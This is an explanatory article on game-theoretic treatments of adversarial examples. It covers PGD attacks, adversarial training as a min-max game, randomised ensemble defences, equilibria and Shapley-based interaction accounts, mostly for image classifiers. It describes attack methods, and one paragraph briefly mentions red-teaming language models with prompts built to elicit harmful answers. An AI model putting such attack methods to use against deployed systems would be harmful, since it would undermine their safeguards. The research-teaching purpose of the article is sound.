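# Game-theoretic explanations of adversarial examples and defences, and how far interactions between inputs account for robustness

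## Adversarial examples and the two ways of treating them as a game

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, called a perturbation, that someone has chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases the input is a photograph. A person sees the same thing as before, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could make an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

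Researchers have applied game theory, the mathematics of outcomes that depend on several parties at once, to adversarial examples in two ways. Some treat attacker and defender as opponents and ask what each should do. Others treat the pixels of an image, or the pieces of a perturbation, as a team that jointly produces the model's output, and ask how much of the output to credit to each member and how much to their combination. The team view has led to the ambitious claim that attacks succeed by disturbing patterns that span many pixels, and that this explains which features are fragile, why defences work and why an attack made on one model often fools another.

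### Attacks, bounds and robust training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moved every value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale in the direction that increased the error. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

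That amount is an example of the bound ε (epsilon), the most an attacker may change any single pixel value. Without a bound the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paint over the panda. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the number of steps between the darkest and brightest values in an ordinary image file, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Whether anyone would notice the change depends on the picture. On ballot images, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found perturbations imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable from 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that perturbations at 8/255 were about as large, on one perceptual measure, as a harmless two-pixel crop followed by resizing, and that in a minority of images they were visible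 on close inspection.

The panda attack takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller ones. It usually starts from a random point within the bound. At each step it computes how the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, responds to each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

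$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\Pi$ the pulling back.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence around this attack. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. They wrote it as a min-max problem, with a maximum inside a minimum:

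$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on image $x$ while changing no pixel value by more than ε. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. The inner maximum can't be computed exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by using PGD to perturb each batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. To check the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly equal losses. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that a gradient-based attacker will not find a much more damaging perturbation.

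The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training at a bound of 8/255, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower. Croce and Hein later combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than fifty defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), earlier evaluations had often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

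RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares its entries with ordinary classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under attack at a bound of 8/255. On ImageNet, a far larger and harder dataset, the best model reaches 78.80% and 62.12%, with a tighter bound of 4/255. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on clean ImageNet images. The newest robust model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

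An attacker who cannot inspect a model may still be able to fool it by transfer, which means making a perturbation on one model (the source) and using it against another (the target). Szegedy and colleagues measured this on networks that classify handwritten digits. Perturbations made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a network with two layers of 100 units to misclassify 20.3% of the digits, while random noise of a larger average size caused it no errors. Perturbations made on the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify only 6.6%, so transfer need not be symmetrical.

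The strength of a transferred attack also depends heavily on how the source network was trained. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy when seven-step PGD attacked it directly, and 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separate copy that was also adversarially trained. When they came from a copy trained without adversarial examples, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

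### Contest and cooperation

Goodfellow and colleagues already described adversarial training as learning to play "an adversarial game", and the min-max problem is a game in the strict sense, in which the defender picks θ to lower the loss and the attacker picks δ to raise it. The order of moves also matters. In that formula, the attacker chooses after seeing the finished model. If the defender can instead pick at random among several models, the attacker must choose a perturbation without knowing which model it will face, and the best strategy for each side can change. Researchers in this tradition study what each side should do and whether an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own.

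A cooperative game, which has no opponents, consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players. If the players are business partners, $v(S)$ might be the profit that the partners in $S$ could make without the rest. The players can also be pixels, which have no goals and make no choices. "Player" then means one of the parts among which an analyst divides a total.

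This difference limits what each kind of result can establish. Analysing the contest between attacker and defender can address what happens when an attacker adapts to a defence. A cooperative analysis describes how the parts of one input together produce one model's output, usually after someone has used PGD to make the perturbation. It could correctly explain how PGD defeats present networks and still give no guarantee against an attacker who reads it and tries something else.

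### Dividing the credit

To treat an image as a cooperative game, an analyst has to define the model's output when only some of the pixels are present. A classifier needs a complete image, so masking replaces each absent pixel, or input variable, with a fixed baseline. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, set a masked variable to its average over different input images. They defined $v(S)$ as the log probability that the model gives to a chosen category, normally the correct one, when only the variables in $S$ keep their true values. So $v(N)$ is the score of the whole image, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the score of an image made up only of averages.

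The number of subsets doubles with every added player, and twenty players have more than a million. Ren and colleagues therefore used the cells of a grid laid over the image as players, rather than single pixels, and estimated their quantities from sampled subsets.

Masking pixels with averages is a convention, and it has a drawback. An image with nine tenths of its area masked this way resembles very little in the training data, so the model's output may depend as much on how unusual the image is as on the pixels that remain.

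Once there is a value function, the Shapley value divides the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in $v$ at the moment it joins. A player's Shapley value is its credit averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

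The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$.

With two players there are only two orders. In an invented example, the players are the head and the body of a panda in a picture. The model's score for "panda", on an arbitrary scale, is 1 with both parts masked, 5 with only the head visible, 2 with only the body visible and 10 with both visible.

| Order of joining | Credit to the head | Credit to the body |
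|---|---|---|
| Head, then body | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Body, then head | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 3 |

The two values add up to 9, the difference between the scores of the whole picture and the fully masked one. Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. They also give nothing to a player that never changes the outcome, and equal credit to players that are interchangeable. When two games are added together, each player's values add as well. No other rule meets all four conditions, which is the usual argument for calling the division fair. But the conditions only determine how to divide the total for a given $v$. Masking with black instead of the average could change every score in the example except the whole picture's 10, and the credit would change too.

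In this example, the head alone raises the score by 4 and the body alone raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 9. Neither part produces the extra 4 on its own, and Shapley values don't show it separately because half is added to each part's value. This surplus is the simplest case of an interaction, which is the amount by which one player's presence changes another's contribution. The cooperative account of adversarial examples relies far more on interactions than on Shapley values.

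### The cooperative account and its rival

Most of the account comes from a single group, which Quanshi Zhang leads at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with collaborators at Peking University and elsewhere. The group has used the same tools on other questions, among them how networks generalise and what makes an image pleasing. Its work on adversarial examples began with transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, made the units of the perturbation the players, one for each input dimension, and defined the value of a subset by the success of the attack:

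$$v(S) = \max_{y' \neq y} h_{y'}\bigl(x + \delta^{(S)}\bigr) - h_y\bigl(x + \delta^{(S)}\bigr)$$

In this formula $h_y$ is the model's raw score for the correct category, $h_{y'}$ is its score for a wrong one, and $\delta^{(S)}$ is the perturbation with every unit outside $S$ set to zero. The value $v$ is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. If the correct answer leads by 3 points before the attack and a wrong one leads by 5 afterwards, $v$ rises from −3 to 5, and the Shapley value divides those 8 points among the units. An absent unit leaves its pixel as it was in the original image, so this game needs no artificial baseline, and every subset yields an image within the attacker's bound. This makes its value function easier to justify than one that relies on masking.

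The following year Ren and colleagues studied a game in which the players are the pixels of the image itself, and took up two further questions. Together, the two papers try to use interactions to explain what attacks disturb inside a model, why defences such as adversarial training work, and why only some perturbations transfer. On this view, attacks mainly damage effects that depend on a large part of the image being present. Adversarial training works because the network learns small, local patterns that are specific to one category, which an attacker cannot easily combine into evidence for another. Perturbations whose units depend strongly on one another transfer poorly because they fit the source model too closely.

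Intuitively, a perturbation works as a pattern. In an example from Wang and colleagues, several altered pixels together form an edge, and the edge may have no effect if a few of them are missing.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier explained adversarial examples without this kind of cooperation, using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the harmful direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Larger images have more inputs but the same ε, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. They tested this on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

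In that linear model, each pixel contributes its weight times its change, regardless of the other pixels. Every interaction between perturbation units is therefore zero under the value function of Wang and colleagues, yet the attack succeeds almost every time, so adversarial examples do not require interactions. Evidence for the cooperative account must show that deep networks, which are not linear, fail in a different way.

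## Attack and defence as a contest between two players

The min-max problem behind adversarial training is a zero-sum game in which the defender moves first. Any change in the loss helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other. *SoK* (2024), a framework for studying what attackers know, treats the order of play and whether the game repeats as key to understanding the problem in practice. Much of the theory covers cases where the attacker knows less or the two sides pursue different goals.

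### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical example, the defender has two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker can perturb an image in two ways. Perturbation 1 fools only A, and perturbation 2 fools only B. The table gives the defender's score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 1 | 0 |

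A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as always using A. An attacker who knows that choice plays perturbation 1, and the defender scores 0. The defender does no better by always using B. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender scores 1. The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table one of the players would do better by switching.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice. Suppose the defender tosses a coin for every image to decide which of the two classifiers to use. The attacker may know about the coin but can't know how it will land, so either perturbation works half the time and the defender's average score is one half. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the perturbation, the defender gains nothing by favouring one classifier. The two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium, and the order of moves no longer matters,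 since either side can announce its probabilities in advance without doing worse.

The method extends to larger tables. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses known defences as rows and known attacks as columns, then finds the best probabilities by linear programming. The resulting mixture is optimal only against the attacks in the table. A new attack adds a column, and the old probabilities may then work poorly.

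### Randomised defences

A real attacker has infinitely many perturbations to choose from, and the defender has infinitely many networks. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that randomising still makes the order of moves irrelevant. Let μ be a probability distribution over classifiers, and let Q be a version of the data in which the attacker has moved each input by at most ε, possibly at random. Then

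$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,x,y)] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$$

The defender commits first on the left side of the equation, and the attacker commits first on the right. Because the two sides are equal, there are always strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and an exact equilibrium exists when the defender mixes a finite set of classifiers. The proof needs only a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition, which the plain error rate of an ordinary neural network satisfies. But the theorem doesn't establish how much the best mixture gains over the best single classifier, and the gain could be zero.

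Meunier and colleagues give an example of when mixing classifiers helps against an attacker. Half of the data sits at 0 on a number line and belongs to one class. The other half is split evenly between −1 and +1 and belongs to the other class. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Under attack, either of two simple classifiers alone gets every point wrong, while a fifty-fifty mixture of them gets 75% wrong. The mixture helps only with the points at 0, because the attacker has to guess which way to push them. Moving the outer points to 0 fools both classifiers at once.

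Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into an exact condition. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the error rates of two classifiers when an attacker targets each directly. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single perturbation that fools both. A mixture beats both classifiers if and only if $p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. The best mixture is then always fifty-fifty, and its error rate is

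$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p)$$

In the two-by-two example, both error rates are 1 and $p$ is 1, which gives 50%. On the number line, $p$ is one half, which gives 75%. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a large $p$ is very hard to achieve for real networks because adversarial examples transfer between them.

A defence that Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Randomization matters* ran into this problem. They analysed two-class classification in which the attacker incurs a small penalty λ, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. Without the penalty, they found a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the decision boundary and the defender has no reason to move the boundary. With the penalty, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker moves only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it, the defender's best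 reply is to relabel the strip where those inputs land, and that attack is then no longer the best. No fixed classifier is therefore the best reply to every attack, and an attack designed to work on all classifiers is always weaker than one tailored to the classifier it faces.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by mixing it with the best reply to the optimal attack on that classifier. The proof depends heavily on penalizing the attacker, which PGD does not do. When the penalty is λ for each input moved, the replying classifier gets a weight smaller than λ, so an attack that fools only that classifier incurs a penalty larger than its gain.

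To test the idea, they trained one network adversarially and used standard training for a second, on adversarial examples made against the first. At test time, the defence used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded by about 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy under an adapted PGD attack, against 42% for adversarial training alone.

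*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports that a defence of this design kept 60.72% accuracy under Pinot and colleagues' attack but only 37.37% under a better one. Adversarial training alone, on the same architecture, reached 45.08% under PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition explains the failure. An attacker who targets the ordinarily trained network can fool it on every image, so its error rate is 100%. If the adversarially trained network has an error rate of about 55%, then $p$ must exceed 45% to meet the condition. This means that on more than four fifths of the images where the attacker can fool the adversarially trained network, every perturbation that does so would have to leave the other network's answer correct.

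Mixtures whose members train together have done better, though not by much. Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks against attacks on the whole mixture, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly more than one percentage point higher than for a single adversarially trained network. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took twelve times as long. Because adversarial training can be unstable, they ran each set-up twice and kept the better run, so a one-point gain is weak evidence. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own training method produced mixtures that were roughly as robust as the alternatives but needed less computation to run, since only one network processes each image. This saving is useful, but the early theory seemed to imply that mixtures would be more robust.

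The defender may not need randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can replace a classifier that adds random noise to each input with a deterministic one that performs nearly as well under attack, by drawing enough noise samples once and keeping them fixed.

### What each side knows

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) describes a game in which the classifier is fixed and both players change the input. The attacker adds $a(x)$ and the defender simultaneously adds $d(x)$, each with Euclidean length at most ε. The attacker wins if the label changes. Pal and Vidal assume two classes and a decision boundary that is flat near every input, so a linear approximation of the classifier's score $f$ decides the outcome. They also require the defender to add the same vector to every input, though the defender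 may pick that vector at random.

Under these assumptions, the attacker's best strategy is the fast gradient method, a relative of the single-step panda attack:

$$a(x) = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

The formula describes a full-length step straight towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat, this is the attacker's best direction whatever vector the defender adds. The defender's best reply is to pick at random from the vectors that put the largest share of inputs out of the attacker's reach. Pal and Vidal call this randomised smoothing, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Always adding the same one of those vectors is equally good, so the randomness gives the defender no advantage.

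The theory implies that a defender should choose the noise to suit the classifier. Pal and Vidal tested an approximation of the defence on small networks that each separated two classes of handwritten digits or two classes of clothing. On the digits, averaged over all 45 pairs, the defence raised accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% against the fast gradient method and from 71.9% to 94.0% against PGD. The fast gradient method did more damage than PGD, which agrees with the theory but differs from deep networks, where many small steps normally do more damage than one large one. This may be because wins in the game are judged on the linear approximation.

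*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) criticises the rule that the defender must treat every input alike, because a real defender sees the perturbed image and can respond to it. The paper also distinguishes this smoothing from the usual kind, whose standard form adds Gaussian noise that is independent of the classifier. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves that the equilibrium result extends to a broader class of attacks and defences.

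Pal and Vidal's attacker knows the classifier completely. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, studied an attacker who knows only what kind of classifier to expect, for instance its architecture, and has data similar to its training set. The attacker therefore has to move first. In their game a generator network $g$ produces perturbed images, and a stand-in classifier $f$ from the expected class $\mathcal{F}$ learns to label them correctly:

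$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)]$$

Here $L$ is the loss of the stand-in's answer and $z$ is a random input that lets the generator vary its output. A generator that does well against the best classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ does at least as well against all the others, which would guarantee transfer. Bose and colleagues proved that the game has an equilibrium if the loss and the class $\mathcal{F}$ are convex and the generator can represent any permitted attack. $\mathcal{F}$ is convex when averaging the outputs of any two members yields another member. Networks of a fixed architecture don't meet that condition, so for them the theorem only motivates the method, and evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

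There is good evidence that the attack works against ordinarily trained networks. With VGG-16, an older image classifier, as the source, it made CIFAR-10 networks of a different architecture, ResNet-18, fail on 96.1% of images, compared with 64.5% for the best competing transfer attack. When the attacker knew the architecture but not the training images, the lead shrank to 87.0% against 84.0%. The attack was far less effective against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, raising its error rate only from 12.9% on clean images to 21.6%, whereas PGD aimed directly at such a network makes it fail on about half. To get their strongest attacks, Bose and colleagues also had to reward the stand-in for accuracy on clean images, which steers the game towards ordinary classifiers and away from robust ones.

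### Adversarial training as a game

A defender wants few errors and an attacker wants many, but gradient methods cannot optimise an error count directly because it jumps from 0 to 1. Both players therefore use a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error count. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitute suits only the defender, because lowering an upper bound on the error also limits the error, but raising the bound may not cause any errors.

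An example with ten classes illustrates their argument. Suppose one perturbation leaves the model with 11% on the correct class, 9% on one wrong class and 10% on each of the rest. The model's answer is still correct, although the cross-entropy is about 2.2. Another perturbation leaves 49% on the correct class and 51% on a wrong one, which makes the answer wrong with a cross-entropy of only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

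Robey and colleagues' remedy is to let the attacker maximise the margin, the highest wrong score minus the correct one, which Wang and colleagues used as their value function. A positive margin means an error, so nothing is lost in the substitution. The defender goes on minimising cross-entropy:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{*},\,y)]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^{*}\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\bigl[h_j(x+\delta)-h_y(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

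Here $h_j$ is the model's score for class $j$. The two players now optimise different quantities, which makes the game non-zero-sum. In practice the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result, so the computation required grows with the number of classes.

The theory predicts stronger attacks and better training, and Robey and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10. Their attack, with 30 steps and a single start, came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading robust models, although AutoAttack uses many more steps and restarts. Their training objective nearly eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, but it did not raise the peak. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy fell from 45.9% at its best to 39.5% at the end of standard adversarial training,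 compared with 45.2% to 45.0% for the new objective with the same number of attack steps in training. By this measure, standard training does just as well if the developer stops it at its peak.

It's also unclear whether the choice of substitute is the underlying cause. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) traces robust overfitting to a later stage of the same contest, after training switches to smaller update steps and the network starts to fit features of the training images that do not hold up under attack. Both explanations could be partly right. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the case for separate objectives.

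Researchers have also set up this contest between language models, training one to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and another to resist them. The attacker can write almost any text, so ε has no natural counterpart, and theorems that assume a small bounded change do not automatically apply.

Even with a suitable objective, the players may never settle on fixed strategies. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Each feature averages $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and the features are independent given the class. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then shift its average to zero or beyond.

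Suppose a feature has an average of $\mu = 0.01$ in the +1 class, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.02. The classifier starts by giving the feature a positive weight. The attacker's best reply is to lower the average to −0.01, so the feature points to the wrong class. Retrained on these examples, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the average to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. If there are enough such features, and the training objective penalises large weights strongly enough, the classifier never converges.

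The game does have an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. To keep the classifier there, the attacker must move each of these features by exactly $\mu_i$, even though it could move them further, so that they average zero and carry no information about the class. A full-strength attack destabilises training because it makes features that weakly indicate the correct class indicate the wrong one, and the next classifier can exploit this by reversing their weights.

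Balcan and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Taking turns produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. The worst perturbation for a linear model has a formula, so the min-max problem can also be solved directly, which gave 70% on both. For a linear classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s, with perturbations bounded by 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% with taking turns and about 80% with the direct solution.

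They did not test deep networks, and one of their own checks suggests the result may not extend to them. The gap on the handwritten digits depended on how thoroughly the classifier adapted in each round. With a single gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. Adversarial training of deep networks usually takes one step per batch of images, which is closer to the single-step case. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* notes that equilibrium analyses of adversarial training had covered only toy models and players that do not change over time.

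In Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, the defender ignores the non-robust features, but must first identify them. In their model, this only requires comparing each $\mu_i$ with ε. A photograph has no predefined list of features, and a deep network builds its own by combining many pixels. The contest between attacker and defender does not determine which of those features are fragile, or why.

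## What an interaction between inputs is, and what its order measures

In the panda example, the head and the body together raised the score by 4 more than the two parts did separately. That figure is 10 − 5 − 2 + 1, which is the score with both parts visible, minus the scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither. A real photograph has many more parts, and the result can change depending on which of the others are visible. The cooperative account sorts interactions by how many other parts are visible, and its main claims are about those where that number is large.

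### A pair and its context

Take two players $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of other players who are present. The interaction of the pair in that context is

$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = \bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) + v(S)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) + v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

If the result is positive, $i$ contributes more when $j$ is present. If it is zero, the two contributions add up. If it is negative, the two overlap, as when either eye alone would be enough to identify a face.

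The strength of an interaction between two players can depend on which other players are present. For example, in a game with three players, let $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2,3\}) = 3$, and let every other subset have the value 0. Players 1 and 2 interact with strength 1 when player 3 is absent and with strength 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 when player 3 is present. Players 1 and 3 do not interact when player 2 is absent, but interact with strength 3 − 1 = 2 when player 2 is present. Similarly, players 2 and 3 interact with strength 2 only when player 1 is present.

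The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized in 1999, reduces these results to one number per pair. The index is the difference between $i$'s Shapley value in a game where $j$ is always present and in a game where $j$ is always absent. This equals the average of $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ over contexts, with the same total weight for each context size.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, kept the sizes apart. Their multi-order interaction of order $m$ is the average over all contexts of exactly $m$ players:

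$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \binom{n-2}{m}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=m}\Delta v(i,j,S)$$

Here $S$ runs over the sets of $m$ players that include neither $i$ nor $j$, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sets.

With $n$ players, the order $m$ runs from 0 to $n-2$, and the Shapley interaction index is the plain average of the interactions at these $n-1$ orders. The three-player game has only two orders, 0 and 1.

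| Pair | Order 0 | Order 1 | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over pairs | 1/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 |

Low and high orders therefore describe the same pair of inputs under different conditions, as *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out. Almost all other inputs are masked at low orders and visible at high orders.

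### Splitting the output by order

The account needs a way to get from pairs back to the model's output, because an attack changes the output. Ren and colleagues prove that the output splits exactly into terms of different orders:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i}\bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \sum_{m=0}^{n-2}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\,I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

The last sum counts each pair twice, once as $(i,j)$ and once as $(j,i)$, so each order has $n(n-1)$ terms and contributes its average interaction multiplied by $n-1-m$. In the three-player game, no player achieves anything alone, so the first two parts are zero. Order 0 contributes 2 × 1/3 and order 1 contributes 1 × 7/3, which add up to 3, the value of the full set.

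The weights make sense if the players join one at a time in random order. A player who joins when $k$ others are present contributes, on average, what it would contribute alone plus the average interactions of orders 0 to $k-1$. An interaction of order 0 therefore counts toward the contribution of every player except the first to join, while an interaction of the highest order counts only toward that of the last.

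Ren and colleagues divide each image into 256 cells, so an average interaction of a given size adds 255 times as much to the output at order 0 as at order 254, the highest. An attack can change the highest-order interactions most but affect the output mainly through lower-order ones, so anyone making a claim about which orders matter has to state whether it includes the weights.

The weights also depend on whether the rule starts from a fully masked image and adds players, as the one above does, or starts from the whole image and removes them. The same algebra gives an exact rule for the second case: the output gain equals $n$ times the average loss from masking one player, minus the sum over all orders $m$ of $m+1$ times the average interaction of that order. In the three-player game, masking one player loses 8/3 on average. Three times that is 8, and subtracting 1 × 1/3 and 2 × 7/3 leaves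 3 again. Under this rule, the highest order has the largest weight, with a minus sign. The interactions are the same under both rules but their weights differ, so there is no single correct share of the output due to each order.

### A large context is not a large pattern

"High-order interaction" suggests an effect that many variables produce jointly. To measure such an effect directly, an analyst can use the Harsanyi interaction, named after the economist John Harsanyi. It assigns to a set $T$ what is left of its value after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets:

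$$U(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

In the three-player game, $U(\{1,2\})$ is 1. The value of all three players together is 3, and the pair accounts for 1 of that, so $U(\{1,2,3\})$ is 2. All other Harsanyi interactions are zero. The value of any set is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all its subsets, so these interactions describe the game completely.

They also reveal what the pair's interaction consists of. Substituting them into the definition of $\Delta v$ cancels every set that lacks $i$ or $j$, and what remains is

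$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} U(L\cup\{i,j\})$$

The pair's interaction in context $S$ is thus the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all sets consisting of $i$, $j$ and zero or more players from $S$. When player 3 is present, the interaction of players 1 and 2 is $U(\{1,2\}) + U(\{1,2,3\}) = 1 + 2 = 3$. One third of this order-1 interaction comes from $U(\{1,2\})$, an effect that does not need player 3.

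A more extreme case is a model that combines its inputs only in pairs, so that every Harsanyi interaction of three or more variables is zero. Each pair's interaction is then the same at every order. A chart of this model would show interactions as strong at the highest order as at order 0, although no pattern in the model spans more than two variables.

A high order therefore means a large context, which may contain patterns of any size. Low orders are more selective, because a small context rarely contains all the parts of a large pattern. For an image of 256 cells, the next table shows how often a random context contains all the other cells of a pattern that includes $i$ and $j$.

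| Size of the pattern | Order 26 | Order 128 | Order 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 cells | 10% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 cells | 0.1% | 13% | 88% |
| 10 cells | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 70% |

If a change in the model's behaviour appears only at high orders, effects of two cells alone cannot be the cause, since they would appear at every order. But a larger change at high orders does not imply that any pattern spans most of the image, because even a pattern of five cells out of 256 has nearly a thousand times as much weight at order 243 as at order 26. How steeply the change grows near the highest orders gives some information about how large the patterns are.

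Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the measure, described an interaction of order $m$ as a mixture and defined a purified version, which averages only the Harsanyi interactions of sets with exactly $m$ members besides the pair. For players 1 and 2, the purified version gives 1 at order 0 and 2 at order 1. Ren and colleagues nevertheless used the mixed version in their work on adversarial examples. They describe high-order interactions as collaborations over large contexts, which follows from the definition. They also describe them as features that are usually global, but the definition does not imply this.

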